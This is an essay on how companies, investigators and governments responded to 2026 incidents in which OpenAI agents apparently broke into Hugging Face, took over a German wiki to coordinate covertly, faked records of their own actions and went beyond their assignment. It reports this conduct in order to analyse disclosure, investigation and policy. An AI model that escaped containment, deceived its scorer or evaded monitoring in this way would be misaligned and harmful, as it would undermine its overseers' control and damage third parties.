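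Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American laws passed so far would not cover the events of 2026. SB 53 comes close because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The agents in July faked records of their own actions, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not deception. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe more likely.

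The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, even more clearly would not have required a report of the break-in. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires reports only of events outside structured testing.

The European law has gaps too. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, sets no fixed deadlines, although news reports have said it does. The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the code allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It is unclear which deadline applies, if any, when agents misbehave without doing measurable harm. The law's duties also begin only when a company puts a model on the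 market. This excludes the research model behind most of the July attack but not GPT-5.6 Sol, so the Commission might still have a case.

OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI had met its duty. Under all three laws, reports go mainly to officials. The laws may make incidents less likely to recur, but a person who distrusts both companies and governments gains little from knowing that a company has reported to a government in confidence.

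A reporting duty cannot reveal an incident that the company has not noticed. In *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei calls for the EU's AI Office to obtain access to models and run its own tests instead of relying on companies' reports. If Reuters' sources are right, though, OpenAI had noticed the wiki incident and kept quiet, so a firm reporting deadline would have helped.

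### Reasons to wait or to hold something back

Early accounts contain mistakes, and the mistakes spread. Fortune at one point dated the attack on Hugging Face to August. The OECD's public database of AI incidents, which uses descriptions written by AI, has two entries for the German wiki, both with the wrong date. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts the start in May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the takeover in spring 2024. A reader of these entries could conclude that OpenAI had hidden the case for two or three years. Both entries appeared on the day Reuters broke the story, so waiting longer would not have prevented these mistakes, but a dated account from OpenAI might have. Companies can also correct themselves openly, as OpenAI did in July when it added dated updates above its original statement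 and left the old text in place.

Full technical details can help attackers. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that other companies also use, and publishing the method immediately would have put those companies at risk. OpenAI withheld the program's name on 21 July and gave it a week later, after telling the maker about the flaw. Hugging Face closed the holes in its own systems before it described them. The risk of further attacks is a good reason to delay details about how an attack worked, but it doesn't justify hiding that one happened. A warning would have helped the wiki's moderator, who spent June deleting the agents' pages.

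Companies also fear that prosecutors and opponents in court will use their disclosures against them. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the same week the company published its technical report, and other states had asked it to keep its documents. Regulators can reduce this fear, and the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But staying silent is also a legal risk, because the EU law lets the Commission fine companies for violations, including supplying incomplete information, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

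If companies reported every stray action by an agent, people might stop paying attention. This is plausible, since hospital staff respond less to alarms when most are false, but nobody seems to have studied it for AI incidents. Many Americans had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in weeks after OpenAI announced it, so the bigger danger may be that people never hear about incidents, not that they tire of them. Companies could list minor incidents in a public log and announce only serious ones. Journalists and researchers could then check whether incidents were becoming more common, and a company that had logged the German wiki incident in June could not have been accused of hiding it in September.

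## What makes an investigation believed

A company's own disclosures do little to convince someone who thinks the company hides things, so people ask for an investigation. An investigation is reliable if its methods tend to produce true findings, and believed if people accept those findings.

People can believe an unreliable investigation. In 1975 an English jury convicted six Irishmen of bombings in Birmingham that had killed 21 people. A forensic scientist had testified that he found traces of explosive on some of the men's hands. Other scientists later showed that handling playing cards could produce the same test result, and the Court of Appeal freed the men in 1991. People can also disbelieve a reliable investigation. Later reviews of the evidence have upheld the Warren Commission's main finding, that Lee Harvey Oswald fired the shots that killed President Kennedy, but most Americans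 reject its conclusion that he acted alone.

### Properties that could earn belief

Outsiders can rarely check an investigation's findings, but they can often check how the investigators worked. Six properties could give them a reason to believe the result:

- **Independence of money and appointment:** the party under investigation neither pays the investigators nor chooses them.
- **Access to raw evidence:** the investigators see the original records, and the party under investigation doesn't select them.
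- **Competence:** they understand the evidence and have time to examine it.
- **Power to compel:** they can force people to testify and hand over documents.
- **Control over publication:** they decide what to publish, and when.
- **A visible chance of an unwelcome finding:** outsiders can see that the investigators were free to reach a conclusion that would hurt the party under investigation.

Most of these also make an investigation more reliable. The last mainly affects whether people believe it, since an honest investigator may be unable to prove that they would have reported bad news.

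### The METR and Redwood review

Three people did the only outside review of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research and was on contract to METR. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, six days on its premises in all.

OpenAI chose the investigators but did not pay them. Wijk and colleagues did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, but this is a minor concern because they used it to analyse the evidence. METR's dependence on AI companies for future access matters more. The investigators acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. However, Forlini reports that Greenblatt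 had publicly listed questions for OpenAI before he became an investigator, so the company did not choose only people who had kept quiet.

The investigators got better access to evidence as the review went on. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" once they had the fuller data. If the review had ended after two days as planned, it might have given a misleading account in good faith.

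The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps in the ten days before that date. OpenAI also assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. Their copy of the message board dated from 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough control of the system to delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that agents deleted many messages, but cannot rule it out.

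Nobody seriously disputes the three investigators' expertise, but the AI agents that did much of the reading made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An AI summary of one episode did not make clear that an agent in the attack had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

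They also had no power to compel anyone to cooperate, although nine OpenAI researchers spoke to them in some depth. A month after the review came out, The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed warnings to top executives months before the break-in. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible for the company to release its models on time. Those emails bear directly on the negligence explanation, and an investigator with subpoena power could have demanded them.

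The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information before publication. Their private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. A statement at the top says that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This reassures readers who trust the three investigators, who would risk their reputations by lying about it, but does little for those who already suspect them of protecting OpenAI.

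The review shows that the investigators could reach unwelcome findings, at least about the agents. They contradicted OpenAI's account of the motive and reported that many agents knew the attack was outside their assignment. But the review largely did not cover OpenAI's conduct. The parties had agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. OpenAI had requested one of these, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how much damage was done and how good the company's own investigation was.

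The review could therefore provide evidence against misuse or a staged stunt, but it could not have cleared OpenAI of negligence, whatever the investigators thought. They also had no mandate to examine whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, and the German wiki came to light nine days after they published.

### OpenAI's report and the demands for more

OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before it came out, and their remit did not include checking it, so their review doesn't endorse it.

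OpenAI's report covers more of the story than the outside review, but gives readers less to check. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it contains almost none of the models' reasoning. Forlini found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's account, which includes code and evidence from the company's systems. The report also doesn't explain why news of the message board failed to reach the people in charge of the July response, which leaves open an important question about negligence. OpenAI was still reviewing how it handles such cases. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed the transparency but would have preferred to be able to trust the company's people.

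Others wanted the evidence itself. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for the industry to study (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, 2026). In August, 28 members of Congress complained in a letter that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). After the two reports came out, Casar's office objected in a further letter that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not a public release.

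Publishing the full records would let sceptics look for evidence the chosen investigators missed. It would also expose working attack methods and stolen credentials. Few people could make sense of the transcripts, which often run to millions of tokens (word fragments). OpenAI could get much of the benefit by giving the full records to several teams it did not choose, including critics, and letting each publish separately.

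Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for an immediate congressional inquiry. More than 50 organisations, researchers and experts supported the letter, which asked for hearings and testimony from OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI security incident should be probed by US Congress, coalition says* (2026). FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* describes the groups as mostly public interest and left-leaning organisations, but concern extended beyond the left. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, told OpenAI that they wanted to make testing more transparent "to engender public trust".

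Congress and state attorneys general can compel evidence, which METR cannot. But elected officials have political reasons to blame or protect a company, and they may know less about AI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announced a demand by 15 states, said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI never released the model that led the attack. An inquiry with legal powers would still need specialists who could read the transcripts.

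### Why criticism is easier to believe than praise

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan's 2006 paper *If They Get It Right* describes an experiment on how the appointment and reports of British public inquiries affect opinion. Participants found an inquiry's report more credible when it criticised the government than when it cleared the government. Appointing an inquiry therefore does not guarantee that people will believe its findings, because they judge it partly by its verdict.

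This could be a bias, since many people already think badly of governments. It could also be sound reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company was negligent. An investigator with ties to the company would report negligence 30% of the time if it occurred and 2% of the time if it didn't. For an independent investigator, the figures would be 80% and 10%. The investigator's independence then affects the credibility of the two possible verdicts differently.

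| Investigator | Reader's probability of negligence after a critical report | After a report clearing the company |
|---|---|---|
| Has ties to the company | 94% | 42% |
| Independent | 89% | 18% |

A report that criticises the company is convincing whether the investigator is independent or has ties to the company. It is slightly more convincing when the investigator has ties, because such an investigator is unlikely to criticise the company without good cause. But only an independent investigator can do much to clear the company, so a company that expects to be cleared gains the most from giving up control over who investigates.

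By the same reasoning, a sceptic can easily accept that OpenAI missed the warning signs Axios emphasised. They will find it harder to accept that no human ordered the attack, because OpenAI chose the investigators and this finding clears the company of something worse.

Few experiments vary only an investigator's independence, and none of the best-known ones concerns AI. A close parallel comes from medicine, where in 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when industry had paid for the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. The doctors noticed good methods, but they trusted industry's trials less whether the trials were designed well or poorly. By analogy, METR was probably right to refuse a fee, and better methods alone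 would not make up for OpenAI's choice of investigators.

### Does a fair procedure help?

Research on procedural justice suggests that people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as what it decides. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reported a survey of 1,575 Chicago residents. Their views of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought these authorities had treated people fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. In an experiment published the same year, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found that people thought a procedure was fairer if they could give their opinion before the decision. People who could speak only afterwards, when it was too late to change the decision, still thought the procedure was fairer than people who could not speak did.

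An AI inquiry could invite questions from victims and critics and publish its answers. OpenAI got to add a question to the METR and Redwood review, and Hugging Face could have had the same chance. How much this would help with the general public is uncertain, because most of the research concerns people with a personal stake in the decision, such as defendants or employees, and most people who read about an AI incident have no such stake.

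Fair procedures probably matter most to people who have not made up their minds about the authority. In a 1998 study by Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind, being allowed to voice an opinion made the most difference to participants who did not know whether the authority was trustworthy. It made less difference to those who already knew that the authority was or was not trustworthy.

### Three earlier inquiries

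The Warren Commission, the Rogers Commission on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) differed in their independence and access. The table compares them with the review of the Hugging Face break-in.

| Property | Warren Commission, 1963–64 | Rogers Commission, 1986 | NTSB air accident investigations | Wijk and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
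| Appointment | By the president | By the president | Permanent board, confirmed by the Senate | By OpenAI |
| Raw evidence | Largely through the FBI and CIA | Wreckage, film and NASA documents | Takes charge of wreckage and flight recorders | Data supplied by OpenAI |
| Competence | Mostly politicians and lawyers | Engineers, scientists, pilots and astronauts | Permanent specialist staff | Three AI specialists |
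| Power to compel | Subpoenas | Presidential order to federal agencies to cooperate | Subpoenas | None |
| Publication | Report and 26 volumes of evidence, with other records withheld | Public hearings and report | Public evidence files and report | OpenAI could redact |
| Unwelcome findings | Officials wanted to end rumours of a plot | Criticised NASA's decision to launch | Often criticises companies and regulators | Possible about the agents, but mostly excluded about OpenAI |

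The Warren Commission was more persuasive at first than people now remember. In November 1963, Gallup found that 52% of Americans thought more than one person was involved in Kennedy's death. In October 1964, just after the commission reported, a Harris poll found that 31% thought Oswald had accomplices. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But Gallup's figure had reached 81% by 1976 and was still 65% in 2023.

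The Warren Commission's dependence on other agencies gave people good reasons for doubt. In 1975, Americans learned that the CIA had plotted to kill Fidel Castro and had not told the commission, although a former CIA director, Allen Dulles, was one of its members. They could also read a memo in which the deputy attorney general wrote, three days after the assassination, that "the public must be satisfied that Oswald was the assassin". This evidence shows that officials had withheld relevant information and wanted a particular answer, though it doesn't show that Oswald had help. Vietnam and Watergate also reduced trust in government over the same period, so the commission's faults may explain only part of the change.

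The Rogers Commission did not look very independent at first. Its chairman, William Rogers, promised at the first hearing not to be "unfairly critical of NASA". Within days he learned that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had argued against launching in cold weather. He then asked NASA to keep people who had taken part in the launch decision out of its investigation. At a televised hearing, the physicist Richard Feynman put a piece of rubber from a booster seal in iced water and showed that it lost its springiness. Anyone could understand the demonstration and repeat it at home. Pollsters have not tracked belief in the commission's explanation as they have for Kennedy's death, but no rival theory has gained a comparable following.

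The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, and the public rarely disputes its findings outside a few famous cases. Because the board is permanent, someone who wonders whether it would criticise a manufacturer can look at its earlier reports. Manufacturers know their aircraft best, so they and the airlines help to collect the facts, but the board's own staff analyse them and the board decides the cause. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash because the company had published information about the crash prematurely.

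Good procedures do not convince everyone, even in aviation. TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, killing 230 people, and witnesses described a streak of light that many took for a missile. The NTSB recovered most of the aircraft, reassembled a large part of it and concluded after four years that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded. Some people still believe a missile brought the plane down, including former investigators who petitioned the board in 2013 to reopen the case.

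### What carries over to AI

The NTSB has already investigated an AI incident, the fatal Uber crash of 2018. It found that the software detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but did not classify her correctly. The board named the back-up driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight. The board could examine the machine, the operator, the company and the regulator together, whereas the METR and Redwood review had to leave out company management.

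Much of this approach would suit incidents involving AI agents. OpenAI's staff could have helped outsiders find and interpret the transcripts without deciding which questions were in scope or what to redact. Standing investigators would also have had time to follow the evidence beyond 13 July. American law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies risk less by being candid. A similar rule could make AI companies less afraid of disclosure.

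Other features of air accident investigation are harder to copy. An aircraft's wreckage ends up in a field or on the seabed, and its recorders have a standard design. An AI company's logs stay on its own servers in whatever form it chose, so the company would have to preserve them before anyone knew there had been an incident. Feynman's demonstration has no easy equivalent either, because a model can behave differently each time investigators run it. AI models also change so fast that the findings of a four-year investigation, like the one into Flight 800, could be out of date by the time it ended.

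Jackson and Ford point out that, as things stand, the next company to have such an incident will again decide who investigates and what the investigators see. They note that Cotra, one of the three investigators, also thinks people should not have to rely on companies to bring in outsiders voluntarily. Her view is more credible because her organization, METR, benefits from the voluntary arrangement.

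### Can an inquiry persuade committed doubters?

Keeley observed that people who believe in a cover-up will simply add the investigators to it, and some do. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen studied Americans' reactions to the case of Elián González, a Cuban boy whom federal agents seized from relatives in Miami in 2000 to return him to his father. People with strong moral convictions about where the boy belonged judged the fairness of events mainly by whether they got the outcome they wanted. Someone who is morally certain that AI companies are deceiving the public may judge an inquiry the same way.

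Committed doubters are a minority, even among people with little trust. Only about a quarter of Americans in the Politico poll dismissed AI leaders' warnings as marketing, and many of them may hold that view only loosely. People with moderate trust in these leaders are the most likely to respond to a good investigation, since earlier research on trust and fairness found the largest effects among people without firm views. People with no trust are harder to convince, but some may doubt only the companies' competence and not object to an outside review.

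An unlikely messenger may persuade some of the rest. The political scientist Adam Berinsky studied the rumour that President Obama's health care law would create "death panels" to decide who received treatment. Corrections were most effective when they came from a Republican politician, who had no partisan reason to defend the law. A similar messenger for the Hugging Face break-in would be a researcher known for dismissing talk of rogue AI as hype who examined the full transcripts and concluded that the agents had acted without orders. OpenAI could have invited such a critic in July, and still could.

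## When governments do too much or too little

Governments can rarely wait for investigators to establish what caused an incident. The NTSB took four years to investigate TWA Flight 800, and AI companies will have replaced the models behind the July break-in well before a four-year inquiry could end. Officials therefore have to decide whether to act while the public still disagrees about what happened. They can do too much or too little, and people who explain an incident differently will also disagree about which mistake the government has made.

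### What counts as too much or too little

A government overreacts when its response imposes greater costs than the risk justifies, and underreacts when it fails to take justified precautions. In a 2012 article, the political scientist Moshe Maor formally defined policy overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits. Maor (2014), in *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, defined underreaction as a slow or insufficient response to increased risk, or no response at all.

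Maor's test for underreaction also works for overreaction. It compares the net benefits of what the government did with those of a sufficient and timely response. If the actual policy did worse, the government misjudged its response. Nobody can observe the response the government didn't make, so someone has to estimate what it would have achieved.

The test also includes perceived costs and benefits. A ban on testing AI agents' hacking skills might prevent no attacks but still reassure millions of people, and that reassurance would count in its favour. Maor's *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* therefore calls overreaction "an objective fact and, at the same time, a matter of interpretation".

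People also disagree about how cautious a government should be. According to *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, the European Commission requires precautions to be proportionate, but the Wingspread Statement, a 1998 declaration on environmental risks, does not. Someone who follows the Wingspread Statement can support a law even if they accept that it costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent, because they would rather take too many precautions than too few.

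*Incomplete assessments* applies these ideas to Covid-19. It judges whether a response was proportionate by comparing its intensity, timing and scope with the scale of the problem, the available evidence and the wider consequences. Researchers can count the deaths from the pandemic, but they still disagree about which governments went too far. They have much less data on harm from AI, because the disasters people fear most haven't happened.

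### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a type of AI disaster would cost $100 billion, and experts put its probability at 0.1% a year. An incident then gives them good reason to raise that estimate to 0.5%. Before the incident, the expected loss was $100 million a year, so a measure that halved the risk was worth up to $50 million a year. Afterwards, the expected loss is $500 million a year, and the same measure is worth up to $250 million.

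People who think the company staged the incident have learned nothing about the danger, so they still value the measure at $50 million. People who think disaster is imminent might put its probability at 5% and pay up to $2.5 billion.

| View of the incident | Yearly probability of disaster | Expected yearly loss | Most that halving the risk is worth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A publicity stunt | 0.1% | $100 million | $50 million |
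| A real warning | 0.5% | $500 million | $250 million |
| A sign of imminent disaster | 5% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

People can disagree about whether a government is doing too much or too little even if nobody has miscalculated. If the measure costs $200 million a year, the experts should want it, and a government that refuses it is underreacting by $50 million a year. Someone who suspects a stunt will see the same measure as an overreaction that wastes $150 million a year. If it costs $1 billion a year, the experts will also call it an overreaction, but people who expect disaster will think it is cheap.

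Officials don't need an exact probability to decide. They can work out how high it would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × size of the harm)

The $200 million measure is worth its cost if the probability of harm is above 0.4%. People who put that probability anywhere between 0.5% and 5% should therefore all support the measure, even though their estimates differ by up to tenfold.

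The people at 5% may also have reacted to the incident more reasonably than it seems. By Bayes' rule, the experts' move from 0.1% to 0.5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 5. Someone who already put the probability at 1% would reach 4.8% with the same ratio, and would disagree with the experts only because they started from a higher probability. Someone who started at 0.1% would need a ratio of about 53 to reach 5%, and it would be hard to argue that the July break-in was 53 times as probable in a world where disaster will strike within a year as in one where it won't.

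The calculation leaves out the benefits lost when a measure delays useful AI products. If the $200 million measure postponed benefits worth $100 million a year, its full cost would be $300 million, and the experts should reject it. The calculation also holds only if the measure works, and developers might move to a country with weaker rules, leaving the risk much as it was. It leaves out who pays and who gains, as well as a reason to act early, which is that a government can repeal a bad law but can't undo a disaster.

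The $100 billion figure matters most. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If the harm were $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, even a 0.1% annual chance would make the expected loss $100 billion a year, and almost any safety measure would pass a cost-benefit test.

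### Why governments do too much

Sudden disasters frighten people more than steady losses do. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) calls an unlikely event that kills many people at once a "dread risk". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans flew less and, for a year, drove more on interstate highways, although driving is more dangerous than flying. Gigerenzer estimated that 353 more people than usual died in car crashes in the last three months of 2001, compared with the 266 who died on the four hijacked aircraft (Science News, *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*).

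*Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior Change* cites a much larger estimate of 2,170 extra deaths. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* argues that Gigerenzer's critics could not accept his design as a test of his hypothesis, because national totals don't show whether the people who died would otherwise have flown. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *9/11, Act II*, later compared regions and found that road deaths rose most where driving had increased most. This pattern makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it doesn't show why any particular person chose to drive.

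Strong reactions to dread risks are sometimes justified. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* compares an event that kills 100 people at once with one that kills ten a year for ten years. The sudden event can shrink a population more over time, because people who die in the later years of the slow one may have children first. Many people who worry about AI also worry about a loss from which nobody could recover, and its permanence is a reason to fear it more than a series of smaller accidents.

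In 2002, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related tendency, which he called probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and think little about how likely it is. He cited an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which participants said how much they would pay to avoid a possible harm. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For an electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. If voters think about AI disasters as these participants thought about shocks, what they want from government will hardly change if the probability of a disaster rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, or if they are reassured that it is low.

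Fear can also spread from person to person. In 1999, Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "availability cascade" for this. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind. When some people talk about it, others hear more examples and start to talk about it too. People with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Campaigners can start a cascade deliberately. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a buried chemical dump. They argued that public alarm in the late 1970s went far beyond the evidence of harm and led to an expensive national clean-up programme.

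Hafsi and Baba (2022) describe something similar among governments in *Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction*. They examined three countries' responses to Covid-19 and concluded that fear builds up and spreads, and that officials then imitate other governments instead of making their own assessments. But governments facing the same virus could also have reached similar decisions independently, and calling the lockdowns an overreaction assumes that they were disproportionate.

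Politicians may also overreact on purpose. In his article on strategic overreaction, Maor suggests that they may do this to please the public, appear well informed or signal an extreme position. A politician who privately thinks an AI ban goes too far might still propose one to force a compromise.

### Why governments do too little

Officials can attend to only a few problems at once, and a risk that grows in small steps seldom seems the most urgent. Maor cites research showing that people underestimate the cumulative effect of a series of events. The AI incidents of 2026 are easy to underestimate in this way. OpenAI's stray messages in May, the alarm in June and the takeover of a German wiki were each minor, and their significance became clear only when people considered them together.

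Repeated false alarms can make people less responsive to warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. AI companies have warned about their own models since 2019, when OpenAI warned about GPT-2, and people who remember that nothing terrible followed may discount the next warning.

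The July break-in really happened, so it was closer to a near miss than to a false alarm. Near misses can also make people complacent. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found in 2011 that people who had escaped harm in earlier hurricanes by luck were less inclined to protect themselves against the next. In later experiments they found the opposite when a near miss drew attention to how close the disaster had come. The agents did little damage at Hugging Face, but they had the access to do much more. Reporting the first fact may therefore reassure people, while reporting the second may alarm them.

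Disputes about causes delay action because each explanation calls for a different response.

| Explanation of an incident | Response it would support |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Limits on how fast companies build stronger models, and proof that they can contain them |
| Negligence | Binding security standards, and liability for ignoring warnings |
| Misuse | Checks on who can use powerful models, and prosecution of offenders |
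| Ordinary fault | The security rules that apply to other software |
| Publicity stunt | Enforcement of laws against deceiving customers and investors |
| Hidden plot | An inquiry into the supposed plotters, and no new rules based on their account |

A government doesn't have to settle the cause of an incident before it acts if it chooses a measure that is useful under several explanations. For example, an outside inspection of the places where companies test hacking agents would help after a loss of control, a negligent mistake or an ordinary fault, and an inspector might also notice a staged attack. A general pause on AI development is much harder to justify to someone who thinks the July incident was an ordinary fault.

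Organised opposition can stop a measure that most people support. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. A handful of AI companies would bear most of the cost of safety rules, while everyone else would each gain a little. However, the companies were divided in 2026, and some of their leaders were asking for regulation.

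### When disasters change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some disasters lead to new laws and others don't. In *After Disaster* (1997), he used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm is possible, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Such events put a subject on the agenda, but what follows depends largely on whether organised groups already have a solution to offer.

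Engineers and seismologists had long campaigned for measures to reduce earthquake damage, so an earthquake gave them an audience for proposals they had already written. No comparable group campaigned about hurricanes, and after a hurricane Congress mostly debated relief for the victims. Congress had argued over oil pollution for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and it passed an oil pollution law within 18 months of the spill.

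With nuclear power, by contrast, there were two well-organised sides, and both could use the Three Mile Island accident to support their position. Opponents saw it as evidence that nuclear power was unsafe, while supporters pointed out that the containment had worked.

The AI incidents resemble nuclear accidents more than oil spills. Campaigners for AI safety had proposals ready in July, including mandatory testing and reporting, but supporters of open models, defenders of the industry and people who suspected a publicity stunt interpreted the incidents differently. The oil spill also left dead seabirds that people could see on television, whereas a break-in by software agents produces few images. Birkland's cases suggest that an incident like this will change what officials discuss sooner than it changes the law.

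### Does distrust lead to paralysis?

The best-known evidence links distrust to more regulation, although people who believe neither the companies' warnings nor the officials who repeat them could instead refuse any new law. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), the economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer compared countries and found that those where people trusted one another less had more regulation. Distrustful people also wanted more government control, even where they knew that their governments were corrupt.

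"Regulation and Distrust" argues that people who expect businesses to harm them would rather have a corrupt official restrain those businesses than have nobody restrain them. Regulation may then discourage people from learning to trust, so distrust and regulation can sustain each other.

American opinion in 2026 fits the first half of this explanation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC between 24 and 28 September. Thirty-nine per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. At least 19% of Americans must have held both views (39 + 80 − 100), so at least about half of those who trusted neither party still wanted the government to make this a priority.

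The research by Aghion and colleagues applies imperfectly here because they mainly measured trust in other people, not in parties or companies, and differences between countries don't show how distrust affects a particular person. Distrust of government can also reduce support for some policies. The political scientist Marc Hetherington argued in *Why Trust Matters* (2005) that this happens mostly when people must make sacrifices for programmes that benefit others. Safety rules for AI companies put the visible costs on the companies, so distrustful voters have little reason to object. They might object more to a rule that raised the price of a product they use every day.

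Distrust may prevent agreement on who should regulate AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten American voters favoured a careful approach but disagreed widely about who should be in charge. A distrustful public can therefore want regulation and still reject each possible regulator. In the United States in 2026, though, the president's opposition to new rules was a more direct obstacle than public distrust.

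### What Americans wanted

Large majorities supported safety standards after the incidents. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

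Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports on a September Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults. Fifty-five per cent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, so about a third were unsure or gave no answer. Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Labow found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly.

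These questions mention slower development but not how long the delay would be. Someone who accepts a slowdown may be imagining a delay of weeks and would object to one of years. People also want things that conflict with a slowdown. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% thought that developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite.

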